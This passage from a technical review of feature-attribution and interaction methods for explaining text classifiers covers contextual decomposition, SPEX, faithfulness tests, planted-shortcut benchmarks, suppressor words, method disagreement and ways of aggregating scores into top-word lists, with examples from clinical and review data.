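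An LSTM often multiplies two vectors. The product (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) expands into four terms, and only β₁β₂ stays in the phrase's part. An LSTM also applies curved functions such as tanh, and tanh(β + γ) doesn't split neatly into two. The method uses an average instead:

½ [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

This averages the effect of β without the context and with it, as the Shapley value does over the two orders in which the two can be added. The value of β after the last word of the text gives the phrase's score.

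In a Yelp review with the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four other methods, including integrated gradients, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure of those methods, since "favorite" is strongly positive in a logistic regression. That seems too harsh, because "favorite" can have a positive effect alone and a negative effect inside the phrase, much as the effect of "bad" changes in "not bad". Contextual decomposition is meant to measure the effect of the word alone, which is more useful for finding out how the LSTM combines words.

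It doesn't answer that question exactly. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the split is an approximation, because the contributions interact in non-linear ways. Jin and colleagues object that γ appears in the formula for the phrase's own part, so the score still depends on the surrounding words. They measure a phrase's effect over many possible surroundings instead:

φ(p) = average of [ s(text with new neighbours) − s(the same text with p masked) ]

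To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", the analyst uses a language model to propose other words to stand beside "very". The analyst then records how much the output of the model being explained changes when a mask replaces "very" in each version, and averages the changes. For "bad" in "not bad", most of the proposed neighbours would not be negations, so "bad" should get a negative score. The difference between the score of "not bad" and the scores of its two words then estimates their interaction. One of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues propose needs only the explained model's outputs, so it works for transformers as well as LSTMs. The scores depend on which neighbours the language model proposes.

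With scores for phrases of every length, an analyst can draw a hierarchy with single words at the bottom, phrases in the middle and the whole text at the top. A reader can then see how the score changes from "bad" to "not bad". *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) builds such a hierarchy from the top down. It splits the text in two where the parts interact least, then keeps splitting the parts in the same way until only single words are left.

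Every group in such a hierarchy is an unbroken stretch of text, so no group can contain both "great" and "ten minutes" until it covers most of the text. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) lets a group skip the words in between, but it needs about n² attribution scores for a text of n words. If each score came from LIME with its default 5,000 copies, a 40-word review would take eight million runs of the model. *PE* (2024) calls this approach slow and criticises both methods for ignoring syntax and meaning.

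### A tree of phrases in clinical notes

The SHAP library's routine for nested groups also produces phrase scores. It arranges the tokens in a tree, joining neighbouring tokens into small groups and neighbouring groups into larger ones. It then calculates Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. When it divides the credit between the two halves of a group, it hides or shows each outside group as a block. It therefore mostly hides or shows "No problems" as a unit, and gives the model fewer texts with scattered gaps.

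The scores in a group always add up to the group's score. If "not bad" is a group and the whole text, it gets +0.4, while "not" still gets +0.5 and "bad" still gets −0.1. The phrase score correctly measures the effect of the phrase, but it is only the sum of the two word scores and still doesn't show the interaction of 1.4.

Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026) took phrases from such a tree in *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*. They wanted to find children whose doctors had written about a speech or language delay without entering a diagnostic code for it. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a BERT model for medical text, on notes from 1,733 check-ups with a code and 1,733 matched check-ups of children who never received one. On held-out notes it reached an AUC of 0.98, which is the probability that it ranks a random note with a code above a random note without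 one.

They then applied the classifier to 7,016 check-ups from 2023, where the AUC was 0.99. It flagged 725 of them with a probability above 90%, and 345 of those had no code. Of these children, 136 later received a diagnosis.

Shu and colleagues scored the groups of tokens in the tree and ranked phrases by mean Owen value to see what the classifier relied on. "Expressive speech delay", "speech delay" and "expressive speech" had the highest values, and all of the top 20 phrases had positive values. They conclude that the classifier relies on relevant clinical reasoning and not on accidental patterns.

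The top 20 phrases are easier to interpret than "expressive", "speech" and "delay" on separate lines. They also rule out an embarrassing explanation, such as the classifier responding mainly to the name of a clinic. But they aren't enough to show "clinical reasoning". The phrase "speech delay" appears in "speech delay, refer to therapy", "no speech delay" and "older brother had speech delay", and the list doesn't show which of these the notes contained. A classifier that reacted to the phrase regardless of the words before it could produce much the same list.

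The tree partly determines where phrases begin and end. Groups in a tree can be nested or separate, but they can't partly overlap. In a note that says "expressive speech delay", the tree can group "speech delay" or "expressive speech", but not both. So the two entries on the list must come from different passages, or from the same wording split in different places.

The later diagnoses are better evidence that the classifier found something real, since they don't depend on how anyone reads a phrase. But Shu and colleagues followed up only the flagged children, so the 39% can't be compared with the rate among the others.

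### Longer texts

Kang and colleagues put the limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 inputs, and designed SPEX for about 1,000. SPEX relies on an observation about language models: of all the possible sets of words, only a few have a strong effect, and most of those sets are small. It describes the model with one coefficient for each set T of words:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

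For "not bad", the coefficient of the pair is 1.4/4 = 0.35, exactly the size of the linear fit's error. SPEX looks for the few large coefficients without calculating the rest. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. A strong interaction leaves a pattern in the outputs, which the decoder uses to identify the words involved.

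Kang and colleagues grade explanations by R², which measures how well an explanation predicts the outputs on randomly masked texts. A perfect prediction gets 1, and always guessing the average gets 0. SPEX improved on single-word methods by up to about 20% on long inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention in *ProxySPEX* that SHAP can score below zero in this kind of test. The "not bad" example shows how. Adding up the Shapley values of the visible words gives an R² of −0.31 over the four texts, because the sums are exact for the empty and the full text but off by 0.7 for the two in between. The linear fit gets about a third, and adding the pair brings it to 1. Correctly calculated Shapley values can therefore have a negative R², which makes them unsuitable for predicting what happens when half the words are gone.

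SPEX can also find interactions between distant sentences. In one test, a language model received 128 sentences from Wikipedia articles and had to answer a question that required three of them. The strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the same three sentences that human annotators had marked.

About 20,000 runs for 100 inputs is still a lot for a large model. Butler and colleagues noticed that a strong interaction usually comes with strong effects of its smaller parts. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of pattern, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to predict the language model's output from the list of masked words and extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words and an image-captioning task, about 200 coefficients described the model's behaviour as well as the full set did. That is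 still rather a lot for a person to read, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than single scores. The method also does worse when an interaction is strong but none of its smaller parts has a strong effect.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) keep the decision trees but calculate interactions from them much faster. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method across 54 datasets, and it can handle more than 1,000 inputs. It can also correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. This correction gets noisier as texts grow, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. With more inputs, it needs far more than n model runs for pairs and far more than n² for sets of three. Exact values for a language model require a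 run on every possible mask, and they calculated these only for up to 25 inputs, so the method's accuracy on a long review is partly an extrapolation.

| Method | Work for a text with n inputs | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley interactions | 2ⁿ runs of the model | More than 10³⁰ runs |
| Contextual decomposition of every stretch of adjacent words | n(n + 1)/2 passes through the network | 5,050 passes |
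| Jin and colleagues' averaging, for every such stretch | n(n + 1) runs for each sampled set of neighbours | 10,100 runs per sample |
| Top-down hierarchy of adjacent words | n − 1 splits, each after comparing many places to cut | 99 splits |
| Hierarchy that can join distant words | About n² attribution scores | 10,000 scores |
| Owen values over a tree | On the order of n² runs | On the order of 10,000 runs |
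| SPEX | Proportional to log n at fixed settings | About 20,000 runs |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs in the tests | 1,300 to 5,300 runs |
| ProxySHAP without the correction | As many runs as the analyst chooses | More runs give a better fit |

### What larger units still miss

A phrase can include its negation and still not show who is speaking or whose view it expresses. "Open borders" is the same phrase whether a member of parliament demands them or accuses an opponent of demanding them. SPEX could in principle find an interaction between this phrase and "my opponent wants" if both are in the same sentence. But it cannot find an interaction with the speaker's party if the party appears only in the minutes and the model never received it.

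The same limit applies to irony. "Thanks for the quick delivery" is praise or a complaint depending on when the parcel arrived. Every method in the table works by changing or dividing up the text, so none can recover a fact that isn't in it.

The model itself, as well as the explanation, can lose links between sentences. BioClinicalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so Shu and colleagues cut longer notes into overlapping pieces and used the highest score of any piece. If one piece mentions a speech delay and another says that a specialist has since ruled it out, the second piece can't lower the score. The model doesn't combine the two sentences as a reader would, and an explanation that showed it doing so would be wrong.

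Even a correctly identified interaction shows only which words are involved. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on the familiar version of the puzzle. That is a good guess, and it would explain the interaction. But the same four words could also matter together because the model misread "away". Replacing the trolley with a runaway shopping cart would help to decide between the two explanations.

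## Whether the scores are right about the model

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on. The newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied partly on "Posting", a word from the message headers. A list of religious words without "Posting" would be more plausible but less faithful.

Comparing an explanation's highest-scoring words with words that people have marked as relevant tests plausibility. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, warn that a mismatch may not mean the explanation method is wrong, because the model may be inaccurate or may reason differently from a person. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. Early tests deleted words in order of their scores and measured how far the model's confidence fell.

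### Removing the top words

Two standard measures develop this idea. Let x be the text, r its top words and p the model's probability for the class it chose on the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the prediction depends on the top words, removing them should lower its probability a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. The first change is called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, so a faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

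The hypothetical classifier for "no problems" outputs 0.9 for the full phrase, 0.4 for "no" alone and 0.2 for "problems" alone. An explanation that picks "no" has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. For "problems" the values are 0.5 and 0.7. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so "no" is the better choice on both measures. In longer texts the measures can conflict. If a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", either word may be enough for a confident prediction, which gives it a good sufficiency score, but removing it may hardly change the output, which gives it a poor comprehensiveness score.

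Analysts often remove the top words one at a time and average the drops. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/K) Σᵢ [p(x) − p(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the text without its i highest-scoring words, and K is the number of steps. AOPC depends only on how the scores rank the words, so it can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on hospital discharge summaries. The model predicted whether a patient with kidney stones had stayed longer than the median. For each of 20 summaries, the researchers removed LIME's top ten tokens one by one. The predicted probability usually fell sharply after the first one or two removals and barely moved after the first three or four. Removing random tokens had a weaker and more gradual effect. LIME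 had found tokens that mattered to the model, but those in the lower half of its top-ten lists had very little effect.

Many of those top tokens were underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your", which Miok and colleagues count as uninformative. That seems wrong for "no", which reverses the meaning of the symptom that follows. Even an underscore belongs in a faithful explanation if the model relies on it. Filtering out such tokens makes the list more plausible but may make it less faithful.

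### Texts unlike any in the training data

Removing words from a text may leave something unlike anything the model saw in training. A drop in the probability could mean that the words mattered, or only that the model handles broken text badly. This objection applies especially to sufficiency, because it keeps just a few words. It also applies to the R² scores of SPEX and ProxySPEX, which come from randomly masked texts.

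Miok and colleagues use an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and chest pain to illustrate the problem. They used LIME to make 500 copies of the note with words removed. For 86 of them (17.2%), the model gave a probability of a long stay above 0.75. One copy with a probability of 0.778 no longer mentioned the woman's sex, her high blood pressure, her shortness of breath or the plan to admit her. A few copies had only ten tokens left and were close to nonsense.

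The study calls this a fundamental flaw of methods that damage the text, but the example is weaker evidence than that suggests. The copy given a probability of 0.778 still mentions diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, and a doctor who saw only those fragments might also guess a long stay. The study gives no probability for the intact note, so it is hard to tell whether 0.778 is surprisingly high. LIME's scores are still a concern because they partly reflect how the model reacts to fragments that no doctor would write.

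One reply, called remove and retrain, is to delete the top-scoring words from all the training texts, train a new model on what is left and check how much accuracy it loses. Texts with missing words are normal for the new model because it was trained on them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often need explanations for models they have no access to. A deeper problem is that the test measures a different model from the one being explained. If reviews with "excellent" usually contain "love" as well, the new model may do just as well without "excellent", even if the old one depended on it. Retraining mostly measures whether a word carries information that the other words lack, which is more a fact about the texts than about the old model.

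Another option is to mask random words while training the original classifier, so that its training data includes gaps. This still tests the original model, but it works only for people who train their own model, and only for gaps like those in training. A third option is to fill the gap with a likely word, as Jin and colleagues do with neighbouring words. The text stays natural, but the new word adds its own meaning. Replacing "no" with "some" before "problems", for example, turns praise into a complaint, whereas a blank leaves it unclear whether there were problems.

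### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by training a model on texts with a planted clue, so that they know in advance which words matter most. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with BERT and an LSTM in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They had in mind a realistic failure in which BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to mostly ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

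They added invented tokens to the vocabulary and used them in three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the class.
- A token determines the class only if another special token is also in the text.
- Two tokens occur together, and the one that comes first determines the class.

They copied some real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match. These copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on either token alone.

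To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, the study tested them on texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. The models trained with shortcuts got at least 99.7% of these right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important ones in these texts.

Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking, in the first place for a single token and in the first two places for a pair. The results for long film reviews were:

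| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

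The length of the gradient at a token's vector is the simplest score in the table, and it was clearly the best for BERT. On the LSTM, however, it usually found only one of two planted tokens. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but did poorly on BERT. A score's success on one model or kind of shortcut is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The figures for integrated gradients use a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. With BERT and a baseline of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, precision ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 across all datasets and shortcuts. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

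The experiments also give some support to training with gaps. LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the unknown-word token appears in BERT's training data for the task and the mask token does not. The gap was large for one shortcut in short film reviews (0.88 against 0.62) and small in most other cases. Deleting words, LIME's usual approach, was worse on average than replacing them.

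These 2021 results cover two kinds of model, with one training run for each setting, and larger language models may behave differently. The planted tokens were also unusually strong clues, so a method that ranks them first could still misorder the ordinary words in a review. The best method for BERT uses the length of a gradient, which has no sign. It therefore doesn't show whether a word supports the positive or the negative class, and a list of top words for each class requires that information.

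### Words that help without being evidence

Suppressor words do well in deletion tests even though, unlike planted tokens, which are strong evidence for their class, they are not evidence for any class. In the 300 invented reviews, "problems" was such a word. The model gives a review with "problems" but without "refund" a 0.75 probability of being positive, and deleting "problems" lowers it to 0.60. This drop of 0.15 is the word's comprehensiveness, so an explanation that highlights "problems" looks faithful.

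*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that deletion tests and attribution methods share this flaw, and that retraining doesn't remove it. In the example with x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, a model retrained without x₂ can't subtract the noise, so it does worse than the original. A method that gives x₂ a high score therefore appears to pass the test.

The result is faithful to the model, because the model's formula contains x₂. The paper raises a harder question about what it means for a model to "use" an input. In the real data, a change in the noise η shifts both inputs equally, so x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Changing x₂ affects the output only if x₁ stays fixed, which produces a combination that doesn't fit the data. So the dispute over suppressors is partly the same as the dispute over unnatural texts.

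Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built *GECOBench*, a text benchmark in which the words associated with each class are known. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Classifiers then had to tell the versions apart. Words such as "heart" are equally common in all three, so any score an explanation gives them counts as an error. In a harder dataset, only the words for the grammatical subject change, so "Aunt" stays in every version.

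They rescaled the scores in each sentence to add up to 1 and measured the share that fell on the changed words. Integrated gradients did best for every version of BERT. On the harder dataset, however, most methods stayed below 0.25, so over three quarters of the score fell on words with no association with the class. No method matched a simple baseline that calculates the covariance between each word and the class without using the model.

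That baseline has an unfair advantage, since it measures what the test rewards. A faithful explanation can also get a low result. In the invented sentence "She thanked her father for his advice", "father" would be the same in all versions. A good model may still need it to work out that "his" doesn't refer to the subject. A score on "father" would then describe the model correctly, but GECOBench would count it as an error.

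BERT may also bring associations from its earlier training, such as those between certain activities and women. Wilming and colleagues found that retraining or fine-tuning BERT's input vectors on the balanced sentences moved more of the score to the changed words. Classification was already almost perfect on the easier dataset. The researchers attribute part of the error to this leftover bias. If they are right, some of the scores counted as wrong in the test accurately described a biased model.

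Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a correction called PatternLocal. It starts with the weights w of a linear explanation such as LIME's and gives input j a new score:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / Var(w·x)

The covariance and the variance come from training examples similar to the one being explained. For x₂ = η, the linear explanation w·x is the signal z, which has no covariance with the noise, so the new score is zero. Applying the formula to all 300 invented reviews has nearly the same effect, changing the score of "problems" from 0.69 to 0.02 and the score of "refund" from −1.79 to −0.55.

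PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than other methods in tests on images. For text, it would need enough training texts that resemble the one in question, which may be hard to find for a long review. Its scores also don't show how deleting a word would affect the model's output. "Problems" scores only 0.02, but deleting it still changes the output. It is uncertain how much any of this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* notes that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

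### How far methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which four methods score the word "eastwood" differently. The length of the gradient gives it the highest score of all the words, LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

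Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most cared whether the top features, their order and their signs matched. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

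A simple measure of agreement between two methods is the share of their top-ranked words that they have in common. If two lists of five share three words, the agreement is 0.6. Another measure is Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. *Order in the Court* used Kendall's τ to show that LIME, integrated gradients, attention and several other methods disagree.

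Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide recent figures for text in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. Their BERT-related classifier predicts whether a medical study used rigorous methods. They chose 200 studies, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of predicted probabilities, so the sample contained many uncertain predictions. Each explanation method had to score all 80,901 tokens.

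Along with SHAP and integrated gradients, they tried two set-ups of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. In both, GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's outputs and finally wrote down a score for every token. In one set-up it could see the tokens, and in the other it worked only with their positions. The comparison used a version of AOPC that also masks the tokens with negative scores and checks whether the probability rises:

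| Method | AOPC, all tokens | AOPC, positive scores | AOPC, negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o with positions | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o with tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

SHAP and integrated gradients were almost equally faithful by this measure, but the correlation between their scores was 0.367. Kendall's τ was 0.192, so they put roughly 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the disagreement may be over tokens with scores near zero, whose order hardly matters. But two methods with the same average can still give a particular word opposite scores, and AOPC can't show which is right.

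The baseline may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used a text made of padding as the baseline for integrated gradients. The classifier gave this text an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, although 41.5% of the studies in the sample were rigorous. Starting from such a low probability may inflate the scores of tokens that support the "rigorous" class.

GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with those from either of the other two methods. For example, GPT-4o counted "pilot" as evidence of rigour, while the other methods and the human criteria counted it as evidence against. GPT-4o had enough data, since it masked every token once and then tried 100 to 300 further combinations, whereas SHAP needed only 86 masked versions for a text of 512 tokens. A short script could have ranked the tokens from the single masks alone, but GPT-4o failed at turning the results into scores.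 It cost about a dollar per study. The result covers one old model and two prompts, so it is weak evidence about current language models, which can write and run such a script themselves.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since two correct calculations can give opposite signs to "bad" in "not bad". Tests with planted shortcuts give stronger evidence of error, because a method's failure to find the decisive token can't be explained by a difference between correct calculations.

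### When the model is trained again

Scores can also change while the method stays the same. LIME's scores vary randomly between runs on the same text, though using more altered copies of the text reduces this variation. Retraining the model changes the scores more, because the new model may rely on different words even if it predicts just as well.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable for strongly correlated features, such as two words that usually occur together. They consider three properties of rankings of features by overall importance in a model. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it puts all the features in order. "Complete" has a different meaning in integrated gradients.

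If two features carry nearly the same information, some good models rely more on one and some on the other. A single fixed ranking of the features must therefore be wrong about some of the models, because a faithful ranking would change with the model. The only way to avoid this is to call the two features tied, and then the ranking is no longer complete.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%, and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. The average is a better guide to the data, but it doesn't describe any one model. A company that has to explain the decisions of the model it runs needs that model's scores, even if the next version would rank the words differently.

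GECOBench gives an example of scores changing between versions of a text model. For one sentence labeled female, gradient times input gave a high score to "she" in a version of BERT with newly trained input vectors, but to the name "Bella" in a version with fine-tuned input vectors and attention layers. Both versions classified at least 96% of test sentences correctly.

### An impossibility theorem

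SHAP and integrated gradients can give an input the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that input, and neither better software nor more computing time can fix this. Suppose two models each have a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 3. Model A outputs x/3. Model B's output equals x up to x = 2, then falls steadily to 1 at x = 3. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real value, so any method whose scores add up to the change in output gives the input a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's.

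*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to every method that is both complete, in the sense used for integrated gradients, and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

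In their set-up, a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the real input, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour correctly, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

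A coin toss has 0.5 for each and reaches the same total, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around its real value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the real input with a line made of straight segments elsewhere, as in the example. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and most methods give the right answer for them.

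For text, the theorem applies most directly to integrated gradients, because the entries of a token's vector can vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument only to inputs that can take more than a few values, and a word that is either present or absent has only two. Still, deleting a word can have opposite effects in two models with equal scores, as it did in the two models of "not bad".

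The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a guarantee that scores are right for an arbitrary network without further knowledge of it, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong. Integrated gradients found 99% of the single planted tokens in BERT's long film reviews, far more than guessing would. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five datasets of tables and three of images, but none of text. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

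Some conclusions about a model are still possible under the theorem. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. Users can also rely on the scores more if they know more about the model, such as that it is close to linear. And anyone who can run the model can answer a precise question by testing the relevant changes. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with ten inputs whose output never changes faster than its inputs do, and ask whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the sensitive models with no false alarms. That is four times as many runs as LIME uses by default to explain one text.

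## From scores in single texts to a list of top words

Explaining 2,000 reviews one at a time produces a score for every word in every review, which is too many for anyone to read. To make a list of top words for a class, an analyst groups the scores by word, combines each group into one number, drops some of the words and sorts the rest. Grouping discards the sentences the scores came from, so "problems" after "no more" is treated the same as "problems" after "endless". Even if every score is faithful to the model, the list still depends on how the analyst combines the scores.

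### Adding and averaging

Suppose word A occurs twice in a collection and scores +0.9 both times. Word B occurs 200 times, 120 times with a score of +0.3 and 80 times with a score of −0.3. Three common rules rank them differently:

| Rule | Word A | Word B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 36 − 24 = 12 | B |
| Signed mean | 1.8 / 2 = 0.9 | 12 / 200 = 0.06 | A |
| Mean absolute score | 1.8 / 2 = 0.9 | (36 + 24) / 200 = 0.3 | A |

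The sum measures a word's total contribution across the collection. It favours common words, so "the" can rank above "excellent" just by occurring often enough. The signed mean measures the average effect of one occurrence. It ranks A first based on only two occurrences, perhaps both in the same review.

B's signed mean of 0.06 makes it look unimportant, although none of its 200 scores is close to 0.06. B could be a word with two opposite uses, like "cheap". Averaging more scores wouldn't reveal this. If the occurrences are independent, B's mean is already almost three standard errors above zero, so a statistical test would class it as weakly positive. The mean absolute score shows that B matters but not in which direction. Reporting both groups (120 uses at +0.3, 80 at −0.3) takes little more space and gives the reader a reason to look at the sentences.

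*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) compares rules for pooling anchors. An anchor is a word that, if kept in place, makes the prediction very likely to stay the same when other words change. One rule takes the square root of the number of times a word is an anchor for a class. This shrinks large numbers but keeps their order, so common words still rank highest. Another rule divides by the word's total number of occurrences, so any word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the top score. A third penalises words that matter for many classes.

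A list of top words can mislead readers who overlook the signs of the scores, even when each word has only one use. Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, trained BERT models to classify what students say while solving a problem together. They averaged each word's SHAP scores and ranked the words by the absolute value of the average. (B would get 0.06 under this rule, not 0.3.) The top words for emotionally neutral remarks were "huh", "wah" and "uh", and all 20 words on the list had negative averages. The same three words lead the list for negative emotion, with positive averages. So the model mostly recognises a neutral remark by the absence of such words. Wong and colleagues print negative scores in red, and without the colour a reader would think "huh" was typical of neutral remarks.

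Their lists also include "alcohol", which pushed the model towards three kinds of problem-solving talk. The students had brought up drinking and driving during a task about how wide a road must be for safe driving. Without that context, the word looks like a mistake. A model that relies on the word would probably do worse on a different task.

### What the filters remove

Analysts often drop stop words from a finished list because "the" and "of" tell a reader little. The model still used these words, even though the reader no longer sees them, whereas the models of Qu and colleagues never received stop words. Many stop-word lists include "no" and "not", so this filter can hide negations.

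A minimum frequency filters out words that rank high by accident, such as names and typing errors. Requiring three occurrences removes A and leaves B in first place under every rule. But it also removes rare words with a strong effect, such as the name of a drug that occurs in two of 10,000 clinical notes. Counting texts is safer than counting occurrences, because a word that occurs 20 times in one letter is evidence about only that letter.

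Merging word forms gives "problem" and "problems" a single entry, which helps rare forms pass the minimum. It can also erase a real difference, as it might between "star" and "stars" in product reviews. The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after merging. If "refund" occurs twice at −0.9 and "refunds" eight times at −0.1, averaging all ten scores gives −0.26, but averaging the two forms' means gives −0.5.

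A list of top words combines the different senses of a word into one entry unless the analyst separates them. Tagging words by part of speech separates "fit" the noun from "fit" the verb, but it doesn't separate the senses in "cheap price" and "cheap plastic", because "cheap" is an adjective in both.

### Keeping the words that survive retraining

A word may score high because of one particular training run. To find words that score high across runs, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, trained the same classifier 100 times. The classifier, built on a multilingual transformer called XLM-R, sorts web texts into eight registers, such as how-to pages, song lyrics and opinion. In each run, they trained it on a random two thirds of 38,760 English texts and scored the words in the remaining third with integrated gradients. They took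 the 20 highest-scoring words from each correctly classified text and averaged each word's scores. For the final list, they kept words that came up in at least 70 runs and occurred in at least five texts.

Before this filter, the top ten words for informational descriptions were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". "Colin" appeared in three runs and each of the others in only one. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th and appeared in 98 runs. To find 100 stable words for a register, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

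Each text was in the scored third about 33 times, so even a word that occurred in only one text had about 33 chances to make the list. "Lollies" made it only once. The model may have misclassified the text in some of the other runs, but most of the instability still seems to come from the models and their scores, since the text itself never changed.

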